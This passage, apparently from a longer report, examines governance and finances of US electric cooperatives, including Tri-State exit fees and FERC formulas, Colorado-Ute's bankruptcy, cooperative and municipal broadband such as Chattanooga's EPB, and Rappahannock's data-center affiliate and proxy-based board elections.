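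Members can also complain to the IRS that their cooperative is no longer democratically controlled and should lose its tax exemption. Smith calls this approach relatively untested, and the early results are discouraging. Georgia Watch, a consumer group, reviewed six Georgia cooperatives in 2015 and judged, from information the cooperatives reported themselves, that five complied with the tax rules. It also found that most of the six had made little or no effort to involve even 5% of their members, so a cooperative can apparently comply with hardly anyone voting. If a cooperative did lose its exemption, it would pay the tax with money that belongs to its members, including those who complained.

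Smith's last suggestion is to bring outside money into board elections. American charities may not support candidates for public office, but they can pay for these campaigns because a seat on a cooperative's board is not a public office. The same legal status that left Black members without the protection of the Voting Rights Act would help challengers, who usually have to reach thousands of members at their own expense. It would equally help any outside group seeking control of a cooperative for its own purposes, which would need only 71 votes at a meeting like the one in the example above.

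## Tri-State and the cost of leaving a shared power supplier

Members who win a board election at a distribution cooperative gain control of its local lines, but usually not of the power plants that supply them. In 2017 La Plata Electric in Colorado wanted to produce or buy 10% of its power independently, but its contract with its supplier, Tri-State Generation and Transmission Association, set the limit at 5%. According to Klass and Chan, Tri-State's board refused to raise the limit and also reduced the price it paid for its member utilities' own solar power. La Plata's customers elect La Plata's board, but they had no vote on Tri-State's decisions. In 2026 La Plata paid $159 million to leave Tri-State.

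### Why the contracts last for decades

Distribution cooperatives began forming shared power suppliers on a large scale around the 1950s, when big coal plants could make power more cheaply than small ones but produced more than one cooperative could use. Federal law later pushed these suppliers further toward coal by requiring, from 1978 to 1987, that new plants running around the clock be able to burn it. About two-thirds of the coal capacity that cooperatives owned in 2021 dates from those years.

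Power-supply cooperatives have traditionally had to borrow to build plants, while an investor-owned utility can raise part of the cost by selling shares. The all-requirements contracts that secured the cooperatives' loans therefore lasted about as long as the plants were expected to run.

The supplier caps local generation because of its debt. If one member puts up solar panels and buys less from the supplier, the supplier saves some fuel but owes just as much on its plants. It then has to charge all its members more per kilowatt-hour. A cap stops a member from lowering its own costs at the others' expense, but it also stops the member from switching when another source really is cheaper. A community that owned a data center but relied on outside suppliers for its chips and AI models could have a similar problem.

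### Colorado-Ute

Long contracts protect lenders against members who leave, but they do little to stop a supplier from building plants it does not need. La Plata had already learned this at its previous supplier, Colorado-Ute, whose territory covered more than half of Colorado. Member cooperatives founded Colorado-Ute in 1941 with $5 each, or $75 in all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Death Spiral’ Sends REA Co-Op in Colorado Into Bankruptcy Court* (1991). Federal loans supplied the rest of its capital.

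Colorado-Ute expanded because it expected an oil-shale boom in western Colorado, but the boom collapsed in 1982. Williams (2009) reported in *Former head of Colorado PUC says state's second-largest utility may be making* that Ron Lehr, a former chairman of the state's utility commission, blamed Colorado-Ute's failure on one coal unit, Craig 3, which it had built to supply the shale industry. In 1986 managers persuaded the board to cut rates in the hope of selling more power, although the western United States had a surplus. Revenue fell while costs rose, and the cooperative borrowed more to cover the gap, which raised its costs again.

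Colorado-Ute defaulted in March 1989, and in August 1990 a bankruptcy judge ordered the appointment of a trustee, who dismissed the board. The cooperative owed $415 million to the REA and $700 million to private creditors, a total of roughly $1,850 for each of the 600,000 people it served.

The REA had told Colorado-Ute's president and chairman that it opposed the rate cut, but the rest of the board never heard of the objection, and the REA did not follow up. Directors did not ask for monthly accounts until after the default. They then spent 40% more on their own fees and travel than in the year before. Federal supervision had worked well for small loans to build rural lines, but it did not prevent this much larger failure.

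When an investor-owned utility fails, its shareholders normally take the first losses. Colorado-Ute's owners were the cooperatives that bought its power, so their customers paid much of the cost. Rates rose 8% in 1989 and 12% in December 1990. The REA had ordered a 24% increase, which the state commission challenged in court.

### One seat each

La Plata joined Tri-State in 1992, forty years after distribution cooperatives formed it. Tri-State eventually supplied members in Colorado, New Mexico, Wyoming and Nebraska, mostly from five coal plants built between 1959 and 2006. Around 2007 its members, including La Plata, extended their contracts to 2050. La Plata therefore agreed to the restriction it later objected to, but it did so before wind and solar power became cheap.

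Tri-State's wholesale price more than doubled between 2000 and 2016. Over the same period, average retail prices rose 67% in Colorado and 39% in New Mexico. One analysis that Klass and Chan cite put Tri-State's delivered power at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, against an average wholesale cost of 4.9 cents. Tri-State rejected a separate critical study by the Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research group, saying that outsiders lacked the detailed data and models to forecast its costs. Tri-State also lost $93.5 million on Holcomb, a coal plant it never built.

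Members who disliked these decisions had little power to change them. Each of Tri-State's 42 utility members had one seat on its board, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale power (FERC, 2021). United Power, which serves fast-growing suburbs around Denver's airport, provided nearly 17% of Tri-State's revenue from members but had about 2% of the votes. The ten largest members bought 60% of the power but held less than a quarter of the seats.

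Giving each cooperative one seat protects small cooperatives from a few large ones, but it leaves a household with very little say. If La Plata's customers replaced their whole board with people who wanted more local solar, the new board would still control only one of Tri-State's 42 seats.

Tri-State's bylaws allowed members to withdraw on "equitable terms and conditions" set by its board, but did not say how to calculate the price of leaving. The other members' representatives on the board therefore decided the price, and their own cooperatives would have to cover any shortfall if it was too low.

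### Four exits

| Cooperative | Left | Tri-State's asking price | What the cooperative paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kit Carson, New Mexico | 2016 | $137 million | $37 million in cash, plus $12.5 million in capital credits |
| Delta-Montrose, Colorado | 2020 | Over $320 million | $88.5 million in cash, plus about $48 million in capital credits |
| United Power, Colorado | 2024 | $1.6 billion | $627 million, of which $296 million is returnable |
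| La Plata, Colorado | 2026 | By its own estimate, up to $291 million more than it paid | $159 million, of which $93 million is returnable |

The capital credits in the table are those the departing cooperatives held in Tri-State. The returnable amounts are advance payments for using Tri-State's transmission lines. A fifth cooperative, Mountain Parks Electric in Colorado, has also left.

Kit Carson is a small cooperative near Taos that wanted more solar power and steadier prices. Tri-State first asked for an exit fee of nearly seven times what Kit Carson spent on power in a year. Guzman Energy, a private wholesaler, financed the eventual settlement. It agreed to sell Kit Carson power for ten years at a fixed price that was 15% below what the cooperative had paid Tri-State, including repayment of the settlement.

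Kit Carson's average residential price rose faster than inflation from 2013 to 2019, going from 9% to 27% above the average for New Mexico cooperatives. Some of that increase may have come before the exit. Kit Carson also now paid separately for transmission, and those charges varied from month to month. The exit did give it the cleaner supply it wanted, with 48% of its energy coming from renewable sources by 2019.

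Delta-Montrose asked for its exit price five months after Kit Carson left. It complained that Tri-State would not provide the information needed to check the figure, and in December 2018 it took the dispute to Colorado's utility commission. The two sides settled days before the hearing. FERC (2020) recorded that both boards had approved the withdrawal. Delta-Montrose also signed a contract with Guzman that let the cooperative generate up to 20% of its own power.

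United Power could not reach a settlement with Tri-State, which wanted $1.6 billion. United Power first offered $150 million, according to EUCI's *FERC sets exit fee formula ending four-year battle*, while The Colorado Sun (2026) puts the cooperative's estimate at about $300 million. It is unclear how leaving has affected household rates at Delta-Montrose or United Power.

### How a federal regulator came to decide

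United Power and La Plata also went to the Colorado commission, in November 2019. By then Tri-State had found a way to avoid the commission by coming under FERC's regulation instead. Federal law exempts a power supplier from that regulation if exempt cooperatives own all of it. In September 2019 Tri-State ended its exemption by admitting a member that was not a utility. Its three new members were a ranch, a greenhouse business and a natural gas company. It then asked FERC to take over the dispute.

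United Power called the new memberships a sham meant to avoid state regulation, but FERC accepted the case and ruled in August 2020 that it alone could set the exit charge. A federal appeals court upheld that ruling in 2022. Tri-State had given up the exemption from federal rate regulation that cooperatives usually have, and it then lost the dispute over the exit charge.

The Tenth Circuit's *Tri-State Generation and Transmission Association, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2026), from the federal appeals court in Denver, sets out the competing formulas. Tri-State wanted to recover the revenue it would lose through 2050:

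lost-revenue charge = present value of (member's expected payments − costs the supplier avoids) over the remaining years

If the member's share of Tri-State's debts and other obligations came to more than this, Tri-State would charge that instead. FERC's staff proposed starting from what Tri-State already owed:

balance-sheet charge = member's share of billings over three years × supplier's debt and other long-term obligations

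The obligations include contracts to buy power from other companies. United Power had proposed a similar formula that would have excluded debt on transmission lines and based United Power's share on capital credits instead of billings.

A simplified example shows how far apart the results can be. Suppose a supplier owes $2 billion and collects $1 billion a year from its members. One member pays 10% of that revenue and wants to leave with 24 years left on its contract. If it left, the supplier would lose $100 million a year in revenue but save $60 million a year on fuel and other costs, leaving an annual gap of $40 million. The example uses a 5% interest rate and ignores transmission.

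| Exit charge | Member pays | Yearly gap left for the other members | Increase in their rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $40 million | 4.4% |
| Balance sheet | $200 million | $25.5 million | 2.8% |
| Lost revenue | $552 million | None | None |

The balance-sheet payment lets the supplier pay off a tenth of its debt, which saves it $14.5 million a year. The dispute was over the other $25.5 million, which would pay for staff, insurance and other costs that are not debts. The other members will have to pay the difference unless the supplier can cut those costs or sell the unused power to someone else.

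Tri-State said that such costs made up as much as two-thirds of the revenue it needed. In its December 2023 order, FERC replied that Tri-State could avoid or reduce most of them, especially since a departing member must give two years' notice. FERC adopted the balance-sheet formula. An administrative law judge had found that under Tri-State's formula, the supplier would collect $9.1 billion if every member left, almost double its total liabilities.

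FERC also required departing members to pay their share of the debt on transmission lines in advance. Tri-State returns that money gradually as credits on their monthly bills for using the lines. Without the credits, a departing cooperative that still needed the lines would pay for them twice. A cooperative that uses the lines too little in a given month to use its full credit forfeits the rest of that month's credit.

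In court, Tri-State relied on a 1989 decision by the same appeals court about Shoshone River Power, a member that had broken its contract by selling its business to another utility. That decision suggested that damages should cover what Tri-State would have earned over the life of the contract. On March 24, 2026, the judges held that a member that leaves with notice and under approved terms does not break its contract, so FERC did not have to award lost revenue.

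All three judges accepted the balance-sheet formula, but they split 2-1 over the credits for lines that typically serve only one member. Judge Carolyn McHugh worried that the credits would raise costs for the members who stayed, according to Colorado Politics (2026). The court reviewed whether FERC had reasoned properly, not whether its forecast was right, so those members could still end up worse off.

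### After the exits

The members who stayed had reason to worry that exit fees would be too low. They had signed the same contracts, and Tri-State had built and borrowed expecting everyone to keep buying. In the example, a free exit would leave the remaining nine-tenths of the business with all of the debt. Higher rates could then persuade more members to leave, much as falling revenue led to further losses of revenue at Colorado-Ute. In Tri-State (2020), its chief executive, Duane Highley, said that a Colorado judge's recommended terms for United Power and La Plata would unjustly add more than $1 billion to the other members' costs. FERC took over before those terms could take effect.

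The balance-sheet formula makes that kind of spiral less likely, because each departing member takes its share of the debt with it. But four more members, in New Mexico and Nebraska, have signaled that they may leave by 2028. One of them, Jemez Mountains Electric, gave notice in March 2026 and hopes to add more local generation, according to JMEC's *Tri-State Exit* (2026).

Tri-State had started to change before its largest members left. In January 2020 it announced plans to retire 904 megawatts of coal capacity by 2030 and add 1,019 megawatts of renewable power, partly to comply with new laws in Colorado and New Mexico. It also offered to let members supply more of their own power, up to 300 megawatts in total. Tri-State's board cannot fully control the pace of this change, because a federal emergency order has kept Craig Unit 1, a coal unit it had planned to close, available to run. In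 Tri-State (2026), the cooperative objected that its members would bear the cost.

San Miguel Power, a Colorado cooperative that sided with Tri-State in court, raised nearly all its rates for 2027. Its basic monthly charge was due to go from $33 to $42, according to *SMPA proposes fifth consecutive rate hike* (Riggall, 2026). The exits don't obviously explain the increase, because this was the fifth year in a row that San Miguel had sought one, and it made the first request before either United Power or La Plata left.

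La Plata left Tri-State on April 1, 2026. Tri-State calculated the exit charge at about $208 million and subtracted roughly $49 million for La Plata's capital credits, leaving the $159 million. La Plata can recover $93 million of that through transmission credits, so The Colorado Sun describes the base fee as about $66 million. But La Plata also gave up its $49 million claim on Tri-State, so leaving cost it closer to $115 million, even if it uses all the transmission credits.

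Chris Hansen, La Plata's chief executive, said in April that wholesale power costs were falling by more than 20%. Members' bills would fall by less, because they also cover local lines and La Plata has to recover the exit payment. Some members had opposed leaving. Big Pivots' *LPEA Will Continue to Get Power from Tri-State After 2026 Exit* (2024) describes a county farm bureau meeting where almost everyone was against leaving, many apparently because they feared higher rates.

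By late 2026 La Plata had been independent for only eight months, too short a time to judge the effect on rates. It still uses Tri-State's lines and has contracted for 40 megawatts of Tri-State's capacity, a quarter of La Plata's winter peak, and for power from one of Tri-State's solar farms. Local hydropower, waste heat and solar panels supply some of the rest, and Mercuria, a commodity trading company, supplies the remainder under a contract that ends in December 2027. La Plata will then be free to choose another supplier, but it will have to pay the market price without the other cooperatives to share the risk.

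## When cooperatives and cities built broadband

Kit Carson and Delta-Montrose, the first two cooperatives to leave Tri-State, also went into internet service after local people pressed their boards to do it. *Cooperatives Fiberize Rural America* (Trostle and Mitchell, 2017) reports that businesses raised the subject at Kit Carson's meetings. Delta-Montrose's board was reluctant until members' demands became overwhelming.

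Broadband is probably the best test of whether the ownership model that worked for power lines can also work for a digital technology. Only a handful of electric cooperatives had fiber-optic internet projects in 2012, and about 60 did in 2017. By May 2025 more than 240 had built broadband networks, equivalent to 29% of the country's distribution cooperatives, according to NRTC's *Rural Broadband Benchmarking Report* (2025). NRTC is a cooperative that supplies technology to rural utilities. The 128 organizations in NRECA's broadband program serve nearly one million homes and businesses in 31 states, according to NRECA Broadband's *2025 Broadband Annual Report* (2026).

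### What an electric cooperative already had

Electric cooperatives own poles, employ crews who work on them and bill every household in their territory. Many had already run fiber to their substations to monitor the grid, which gave them the backbone of an internet network. The REA's successor at the Department of Agriculture lends for broadband as well as power lines. Private companies had left many customers unserved. Trostle and Mitchell cite federal figures showing that 39% of rural Americans lacked broadband, compared with 4% of urban Americans.

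Electric cooperatives' rights of way did not always clearly cover broadband. A landowner sued Rappahannock Electric in Virginia, arguing that its plan to offer broadband violated its easements, and the cooperative dropped out of a federal subsidy auction. Brian O'Hara of NRECA described the case in the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *How Rural Internet Access is Being Transformed by Electric Cooperatives*. Rappahannock later agreed to help build a network on which a neighboring cooperative's subsidiary, Firefly, would sell the service. Indiana changed its law to make clear that cooperatives could use their poles and easements for internet service, according to the institute.

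Boards had reasons to hesitate. Some cooperatives had lost money on propane, and others had invested in satellite television or in nuclear plants that went far over budget. O'Hara compared the cost of a broadband network to that of doubling the infrastructure a cooperative owns. He also repeated a member's remark that nobody calls the electric company about a broken toaster, but people do call their internet provider when a new television won't connect.

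At Co-Mo Electric in Missouri, members went door to door and gave out yard signs to build support for a broadband network. The federal government rejected the cooperative's applications for stimulus money several times, so Co-Mo financed the network itself. Members seem to have had more influence over these decisions than they usually have over board elections. They knew their internet was slow, whereas members of Pedernales could not easily find out about a padded legal bill.

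### Paying for the network

NRTC surveyed 78 cooperatives with broadband networks. The median project cost $110 million, took five years to build and ran past 29,600 homes and 1,500 businesses. About 48% of the homes subscribed, at $72 a month, and about 32% of the businesses did, at $141. Each median can come from a different cooperative, so the figures together may not match any single project.

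NRTC gives no break-even period, but its figures allow a rough estimate. At those prices the network would take in $13.1 million a year. Maintenance costs $1.1 million, and the median staff is 20. If each employee costs $100,000, about $10 million is left to repay the debt. If the cooperative borrowed the whole $110 million at 5%, the time to repay it would be:

years to repay = −ln(1 − debt × interest rate ÷ yearly surplus) ÷ ln(1 + interest rate)

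| Homes subscribing | Grant | Years to repay, once subscriptions reach this level |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | None | 16 |
| 48% | One-third of the cost | 9 |
| 35% | None | 36 |
| 30% | None | Never, because the surplus is less than the interest |

These estimates are optimistic because they leave out the cost of connecting to the wider internet and of replacing the network's electronics, which NRTC expects every five to seven years. Subscriptions matter so much because most of the cost is fixed, as it was for rural power lines. Grants matter too, and every cooperative in the survey had received at least one. Another 62 cooperatives have provisional awards from the federal government's $42.5 billion broadband program.

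The cost per home passed was about 2.5 times as high in the sparsest territories as in the densest. O'Hara estimated that a network needs around eight customers per mile to manage without a subsidy. That is the average for electric cooperatives, so many fall short. Costs are also rising. According to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *National Fiber Buildout Goes Local* (2026), an engineering director at Glo Fiber, a private provider, said that rural lines that once cost $20,000 to $25,000 a mile can now cost $100,000.

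Some cooperatives improve the average by building in nearby towns. In NRTC's survey, 63% had built or were building outside their members' territory. Customers there help pay for the network but have no vote unless the cooperative admits them as members.

Internet customers can often switch providers, a protection that electricity customers usually lack. Nine in ten cooperatives told NRTC that competition had increased over the previous three years. A cooperative that runs its internet business badly may therefore lose customers long before anyone challenges its board, although it would still owe the debt.

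### Chattanooga's network

Chattanooga's Electric Power Board, now called EPB, is a municipal utility with an appointed five-member board. It began planning a fiber network in 2005 to automate its electric grid, then realized that the same cables could carry internet service. It finished the network by 2010 at a cost of $396 million, according to *How Does High-Speed Broadband Benefit a Community?* (Lobo, 2025). The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Study Finds Chattanooga Fiber Network 10-Year ROI* puts the cost at about $220 million, probably because it leaves out the grid equipment. A federal stimulus grant of $111.5 million paid for part of the project.

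Early studies estimated that 30% to 35% of potential customers would have to subscribe for the network to break even. EPB passed 35% within three years, and by 2025 it served 70% of homes and more than 40% of businesses. In the year to June 2025 its fiber business took in $195.1 million and spent $157.5 million, including transfers to the city, as EPB (2025) reported in its audited accounts.

Critics accused EPB of using electricity customers' money to undercut private companies. Lobo and a co-author reply that the fiber business now supports the electric system and keeps rates down. The fiber business does make a surplus, which is consistent with their claim. But the electric system owes all of EPB's $372.8 million in bond debt, much of which comes from recent borrowing for the grid. If fiber customers had not signed up in the early years, electricity customers would probably have had to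 cover some of the loss.

A city utility can also have customers who are not city voters. EPB serves parts of six counties, three of them in Georgia, where customers cannot vote for the city officials who oversee it.

### How much the city gained

In November 2025, EPB announced that its network and automated grid had produced $5.3 billion in community benefit since 2010 and supported 10,420 jobs (EPB, 2025). EPB attributed the estimate to Bento Lobo, an economist at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga. It did not say who paid for the research, and the public record leaves this unclear. The university identifies Lobo's co-author, William Plank, as an EPB employee, so EPB helped write the evaluation of its own project. Lobo also made the earlier estimates, including a 2011 projection that *The realized value of fiber infrastructure in Hamilton County, Tennessee* (Lobo, 2015) compares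 with later results.

The method is a bigger problem than the authorship. About $3.73 billion of the total is broadband's contribution to the county's economy. To calculate it, Lobo and Plank took EPB's fiber revenue and added the further spending it caused, which they estimated with a standard economic model at 67 cents for every dollar. On that ratio, roughly $2.2 billion of the "benefit" is what customers paid EPB.

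Lobo and Plank assume that none of this revenue would have existed without EPB's network. But Comcast, AT&T and Charter also sold internet service in the area, and many of EPB's customers would presumably have bought it from them. There could still be a local gain, because money paid to a national company may leave the county sooner, but it would be much smaller than $3.73 billion. Lobo and Plank also don't compare the area with similar cities that lacked a public network, so their calculation can't show how many of the jobs would have come anyway.

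A less prominent figure makes a better case for the network. Lobo and Plank estimated how much more customers would have been willing to pay than EPB charged them:

yearly gain = (monthly amount customers would pay − monthly price) × households × 12

Households were willing to pay $126.84 a month for the slower of EPB's two main services but paid $57.99. Across nearly 119,000 households and both services, the gain was $98 million a year. Lobo's total for 2011 to 2025 appears to include only one year of this gain. At that rate, customers' gains would equal the cost of the whole project in about four years. The $98 million is probably more than EPB added, because households could still have bought a slower connection without it. If only half of the gain counts, it would take about eight years to match the cost, and the network has run for more than fifteen.

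Evidence about competition is mixed. In 2014 EPB offered 1,000 megabits per second, while Comcast's fastest local service was 150. Rivals have since improved their service, and their prices per megabit have dropped sharply, but Lobo notes that prices fell similarly in the rest of the country.

### Provo and state limits on cities

Provo, Utah, also owned its electric utility. In 2004 it borrowed $39.5 million to build a fiber network called iProvo. A 2001 state law put heavy conditions on cities that sold internet service directly to households, so Provo sold wholesale access to private companies, which signed up the customers. By 2008 about 10,000 customers had subscribed, or roughly a third of the city's households. That was close to the share Chattanooga needed to break even, but Provo received only the wholesale portion of each bill and could not cover its debt payments.

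In 2008 Provo sold the network for $40.6 million to Broadweave, a private company that was supposed to make the bond payments. Broadweave and its successor struggled to make them. In 2013 the city sold the network to Google for $1. The city still owed the bonds, and residents paid for them through a charge of $5.35 a month on their utility bills.

Provo's experience supports the argument that city networks should be restricted because residents carry the risk when officials misjudge a competitive business. Private companies also argue that a city can borrow more cheaply than they can and may control the poles they need. But Utah's restriction probably made Provo's failure more likely, because it discouraged the city from selling service directly to customers, as Chattanooga did.

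About sixteen states had restrictions on municipal broadband in 2024. Existing providers have helped write such rules. In North Carolina, Time Warner Cable lobbied for a 2011 law limiting city networks after the city of Wilson had built one. Comcast and Tennessee's cable association also sued to stop EPB's network before it opened, but judges dismissed their cases.

Tennessee let EPB sell internet service only where it sold electricity. When people just outside that area asked for service, EPB petitioned the Federal Communications Commission to override the state's limit. The commission agreed in 2015, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision the next year, so EPB still could not serve those households.

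Cooperatives are in a stronger legal position than cities. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 forbids states from barring "any entity" from offering telecommunications. In 2004 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the provision does not protect cities, which are creations of the state. Trostle and Mitchell argue that it does protect cooperatives, though few want to spend money proving it. A 1999 North Carolina law kept cooperatives from using Agriculture Department funds for broadband, and some worked around the restriction until the legislature removed it in 2019. Tennessee clarified in 2017 that its cooperatives could build internet networks, though they too could serve only their own electric territory as of O'Hara's 2023 interview.

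### Renting out space or running the computers

A local utility with fiber, land and spare substation capacity has much of what a small data center needs. The Fiber Broadband Association's *Opportunities for Rural Providers in the Age of Distributed AI* (2025) urges rural internet providers and cooperatives to put computers in buildings they already own. This is called edge computing because the computers are close to their users instead of in a distant hyperscale data center. The association is an industry body whose members would benefit from more fiber construction.

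The association claims that cooperatives could power small sites within six months, compared with six to ten years for large ones. A data center that runs day and night would also spread the cost of the grid over more electricity. As evidence of demand, the association cites the vacancy rate for rentable U.S. data center space, which fell from 12.5% to 1.6% in the decade to 2025. That shows a national shortage, but it doesn't show that tenants want to rent a few racks in a small town.

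The proposal covers several businesses that give a community very different amounts of control. The ratings below are the association's, and it gives no prices or costs to support them.

| Business | Who owns the computers | Who decides what they run | Capital needed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting rack space | Tenant | Tenant | Low to moderate | Low |
| Renting out servers | Utility | Tenant | Moderate | Low to moderate |
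| Renting out AI chips (GPUs) | Utility | Tenant | High | Moderate |
| Selling AI inference | Utility | Utility, within what customers will buy | Moderate to high | Moderate |

A cooperative that rents out rack space earns money for its members but gives them no say over the AI its tenants run. Renting out chips is financially riskier, because chips lose value quickly, and tenants still control the AI. The cooperative's board can choose the models, set privacy rules or reserve capacity for local schools only if the cooperative runs the inference service itself. The association rates inference among the most strategically valuable options but recommends rack and server rental as a safer start. A cautious board could reasonably follow that advice and never move on to inference, leaving members with no influence over AI.

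EPB has gone further than renting out space, though with quantum computers, an experimental technology separate from the chips that run AI models. In September 2026, it launched an IonQ machine at its own quantum center (EPB, 2026). EPB sells access commercially, and *How EPB is bringing quantum computing within reach of Chattanooga’s small businesses* (Dassow, 2026) describes efforts to open the machine to local firms. EPB expects its quantum projects to bring up to $1.1 billion in benefits by 2035. That forecast, from the same study by Lobo and Plank, is more speculative than their broadband estimates because the market hardly exists yet.

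The German city of Wolfsburg owns a telecommunications provider, Wobcom, which Rice (2025) discusses in *A Future Vision of Data Centres* as a possible example of a community-owned data center. André Ullrich, a researcher at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, does not think it qualifies, because he believes the people who run, maintain and use the facility should hold power over it. Nubo, a Belgian cooperative, comes closer to that standard. It stores email and files on servers it owns, and its customers become members who can take part in decisions.

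## Data centers in cooperative territory: Rappahannock and Sulphur Springs Valley

An electric cooperative can become deeply involved in AI without owning any computers, by supplying power to the data centers that developers want to build on cheap rural land. Many power-supply cooperatives have peak loads of 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts. According to NRECA, developers are asking them to serve new sites of 500 to 1,000 megawatts each, so one customer could need as much power as all of a cooperative's existing members combined.

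A data center could lower everyone else's bills by paying part of the fixed cost of poles and substations. The San Luis Valley cooperative in Colorado has spare capacity because its farmers irrigate less than they used to. Its chief executive hopes for a data center of just two megawatts, which would replace a ski resort as the cooperative's biggest customer, according to Straight Arrow News' *Why rural electric co-ops hope data centers can help keep rates low* (2026). Rayburn, a cooperative in Texas, already serves about 300 megawatts of data centers and expects another 1,300 by 2030. One of its executives said the data centers had helped lower rates but did not say by how much.

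Cathy Kunkel, an analyst at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, told Straight Arrow News that a small cooperative faces serious financial risk when it depends on one customer. She added that members have little recourse against bad decisions where no state commission oversees the cooperative. Rappahannock Electric in Virginia and Sulphur Springs Valley Electric in Arizona must both submit some of their data center plans to a state commission, so their members are better protected than those of many other cooperatives.

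### Rappahannock's elections

Rappahannock has more than 182,000 connections in 22 counties. In 2018 a member group called Repower REC complained that the cooperative's nine directors barred members from watching board meetings and would not disclose what each director earned. Directors generally received $2,000 a month plus $500 for each day of cooperative work, and in 2017 their total pay ranged from $13,500 to $48,950, according to Virginia Places' *Rappahannock Electric Cooperative*. The group asked the State Corporation Commission, Virginia's utility regulator, to change the cooperative's bylaws. In response, the board began publishing directors' pay, tax returns and minutes.

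Rappahannock Electric Cooperative's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2021) show that the board went into closed session on August 11 to discuss legal and personnel matters, negotiations with third parties, and business covered by nondisclosure agreements. Data center developers usually want to negotiate under such agreements, so the members most interested in a deal may learn little about it from the minutes until the board has agreed to it.

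That evening the cooperative held its annual meeting. Most participating members fill in a proxy form, on which they can name a candidate or leave the choice to the board. Virginia Places, citing the certified tally, reports that members clearly preferred one of the five candidates for the Region VIII seat. The board then cast all its undesignated proxies for the fourth-place candidate, who won. Rappahannock Electric Cooperative's *REC Member-Owners Elect 3 Board Members at Annual Meeting* (2021) identifies the winner as Eric Paulson and reports that more than 16,000 people took part.

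Suppose 16,000 members take part in a hypothetical election and 30% of them return undesignated proxies, which gives the board 4,800 votes to cast. Of the other 11,200 votes, the leader receives 35%, or 3,920, and the fourth-placed candidate receives 12%, or 1,344. If the board backs the fourth-placed candidate, that candidate wins with 6,144 votes. With the same split among the other voters, the board could elect the fourth-placed candidate with any share of undesignated proxies above about 19%.

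Rappahannock still used proxies in 2026. Members could fill in the proxy form by July 31, or register during a five-day window to vote live at an online meeting on August 5, according to Rappahannock Electric Cooperative's *2026 Director Elections Open* (2026). More than 16,500 took part, and all three incumbents kept their seats, as did the three who stood in 2025. Turnout was about 9% if each of the 182,000 connections is counted as one member, but it was probably a little higher because some members have more than one connection. In 2021, about 12,000 members who were behind on their bills had 14,000 accounts. If that ratio holds for all members, Rappahannock has about 156,000 members and turnout was close to 11%.

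Rappahannock Electric Cooperative's *Director Elections, Growth Updates Shape 2026 REC Annual Meeting* (2026) counts members who named a candidate together with those who left the choice to the board, so it is unclear whether the board's proxies decided any of the three seats. Even without the proxies, members who disliked the board's approach to data centers would need to win two years' elections to replace a majority, because three of the nine seats come up each year.

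### An affiliate to buy the power

Rappahannock Electric Cooperative served no data centers in October 2024, so its *2024 Data Center Forecast* relies on usage patterns from Dominion Energy, a neighboring investor-owned utility, and on information from prospective customers. It projects that data centers will need 830 megawatts in 2030, 2,167 in 2035 and 3,333 from 2041. It assumes no growth after 2041 because the market was so new.

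The cooperative cannot simply turn these customers away. Virginia requires it to serve everyone in its territory, including data centers, so directors who opposed them could negotiate harder terms but probably could not refuse service. Its answer was to set up an affiliate, Hyperscale Energy Services, which divides the work as follows:

1. The data center pays in advance for the local lines and substations it needs.
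2. Rappahannock builds them and charges the data center for delivering power.
3. A separate company under Hyperscale Energy Services buys the power on the regional wholesale market and sells it to the data center.

Rappahannock plans to create another such company for each new project. If wholesale prices jump or a data center closes, that company is supposed to bear the loss so that it doesn't raise households' bills.

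As at Cobb, one person, John Hewa, runs both the cooperative and the affiliate, and members have no direct vote on who runs the affiliate. But Rappahannock, unlike Cobb, owns all of its affiliate, so any profit belongs to the cooperative.

In January 2024, Rappahannock asked the Virginia State Corporation Commission to confirm that the affiliate could sell power to the cooperative's members at unregulated prices. It said no cooperative in Virginia had used such an arrangement before. The commissioners had doubts. Their *Order Inviting Comments* (2024) asked whether a data center could choose regulated service instead, and whether the commission would be giving up its authority over what the data center paid. It also asked about alternatives. Mecklenburg Electric, for example, already served a data center under a special rate the commission had approved.

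Rappahannock Electric Cooperative says the commission has since approved its agreement with the affiliate. The cooperative had applied for that approval separately, so the approval alone does not resolve the commissioners' questions about unregulated sales.

Prepayment addresses the most obvious risk, that a customer leaves before its new line is paid for, but it does less to prevent losses on the power itself. The affiliate may have committed to buy electricity for a customer that then leaves, and Rappahannock could lose any money it has put into the affiliate. If the cooperative has guaranteed the affiliate's debts, members could lose more. Paying for local lines also does not cover the cost of new power plants and long-distance lines elsewhere in the region. NRECA has asked federal regulators to make sure that other customers do not pay for transmission upgrades if a large project does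 not go ahead.

Other cooperatives try to screen out weak projects earlier. Arkansas Electric, the power supplier in the 1983 Supreme Court case, charges developers $1,000 per megawatt to study a request, or $1 million for a 1,000-megawatt site. Wabash Valley in Indiana charges a flat $50,000 for any site of at least 35 megawatts. In March 2026, seven technology companies pledged to pay for their power and grid upgrades even if they stopped needing the electricity, but Straight Arrow News notes that the pledge is not legally binding.

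### One vote and most of the sales

Rappahannock's petition treats the data centers as members, so under equal voting each would have one vote among well over 100,000. A data center could buy more power than all the households combined and still be unable to elect a director on its own. Its influence would come from its power contract, because a board that relied on one customer for most of its revenue would find it hard to ignore that customer's wishes.

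How the data center buys its power also affects the cooperative's tax exemption, which requires at least 85% of its income to come from members. Suppose existing members pay $500 million a year, and a data center pays $1 billion for power and $50 million for delivery. In the last row, the affiliate also pays the cooperative a $20 million dividend, which would count as non-member income.

| How the data center buys power | Cooperative's income from members | Share of its income | Exempt? |
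|---|---|---|---|
| From the cooperative, as a member | $1,550 million | 100% | Yes |
| From the cooperative, as a non-member | $500 million | 32% | No |
| From a separately taxed affiliate, with delivery as a member | $550 million | 96% | Yes |

In the third case, the cooperative could receive up to about $97 million a year from the affiliate and other non-member sources and still pass the test, provided the affiliate is taxed separately. Federal tax law normally treats a limited liability company with one owner as part of that owner, unless the company chooses to be taxed separately. Without that choice, the $1 billion would count as the cooperative's own income, and the cooperative would pass the test only if the data center were a member.

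The affiliate also affects who earns capital credits. If the data center bought everything from the cooperative as a member, it would earn 68% of each year's new credits, in line with its share of purchases. If it paid the cooperative only for delivery, it would earn about 9%, and households would keep most of the new credits, although the surplus might be smaller.

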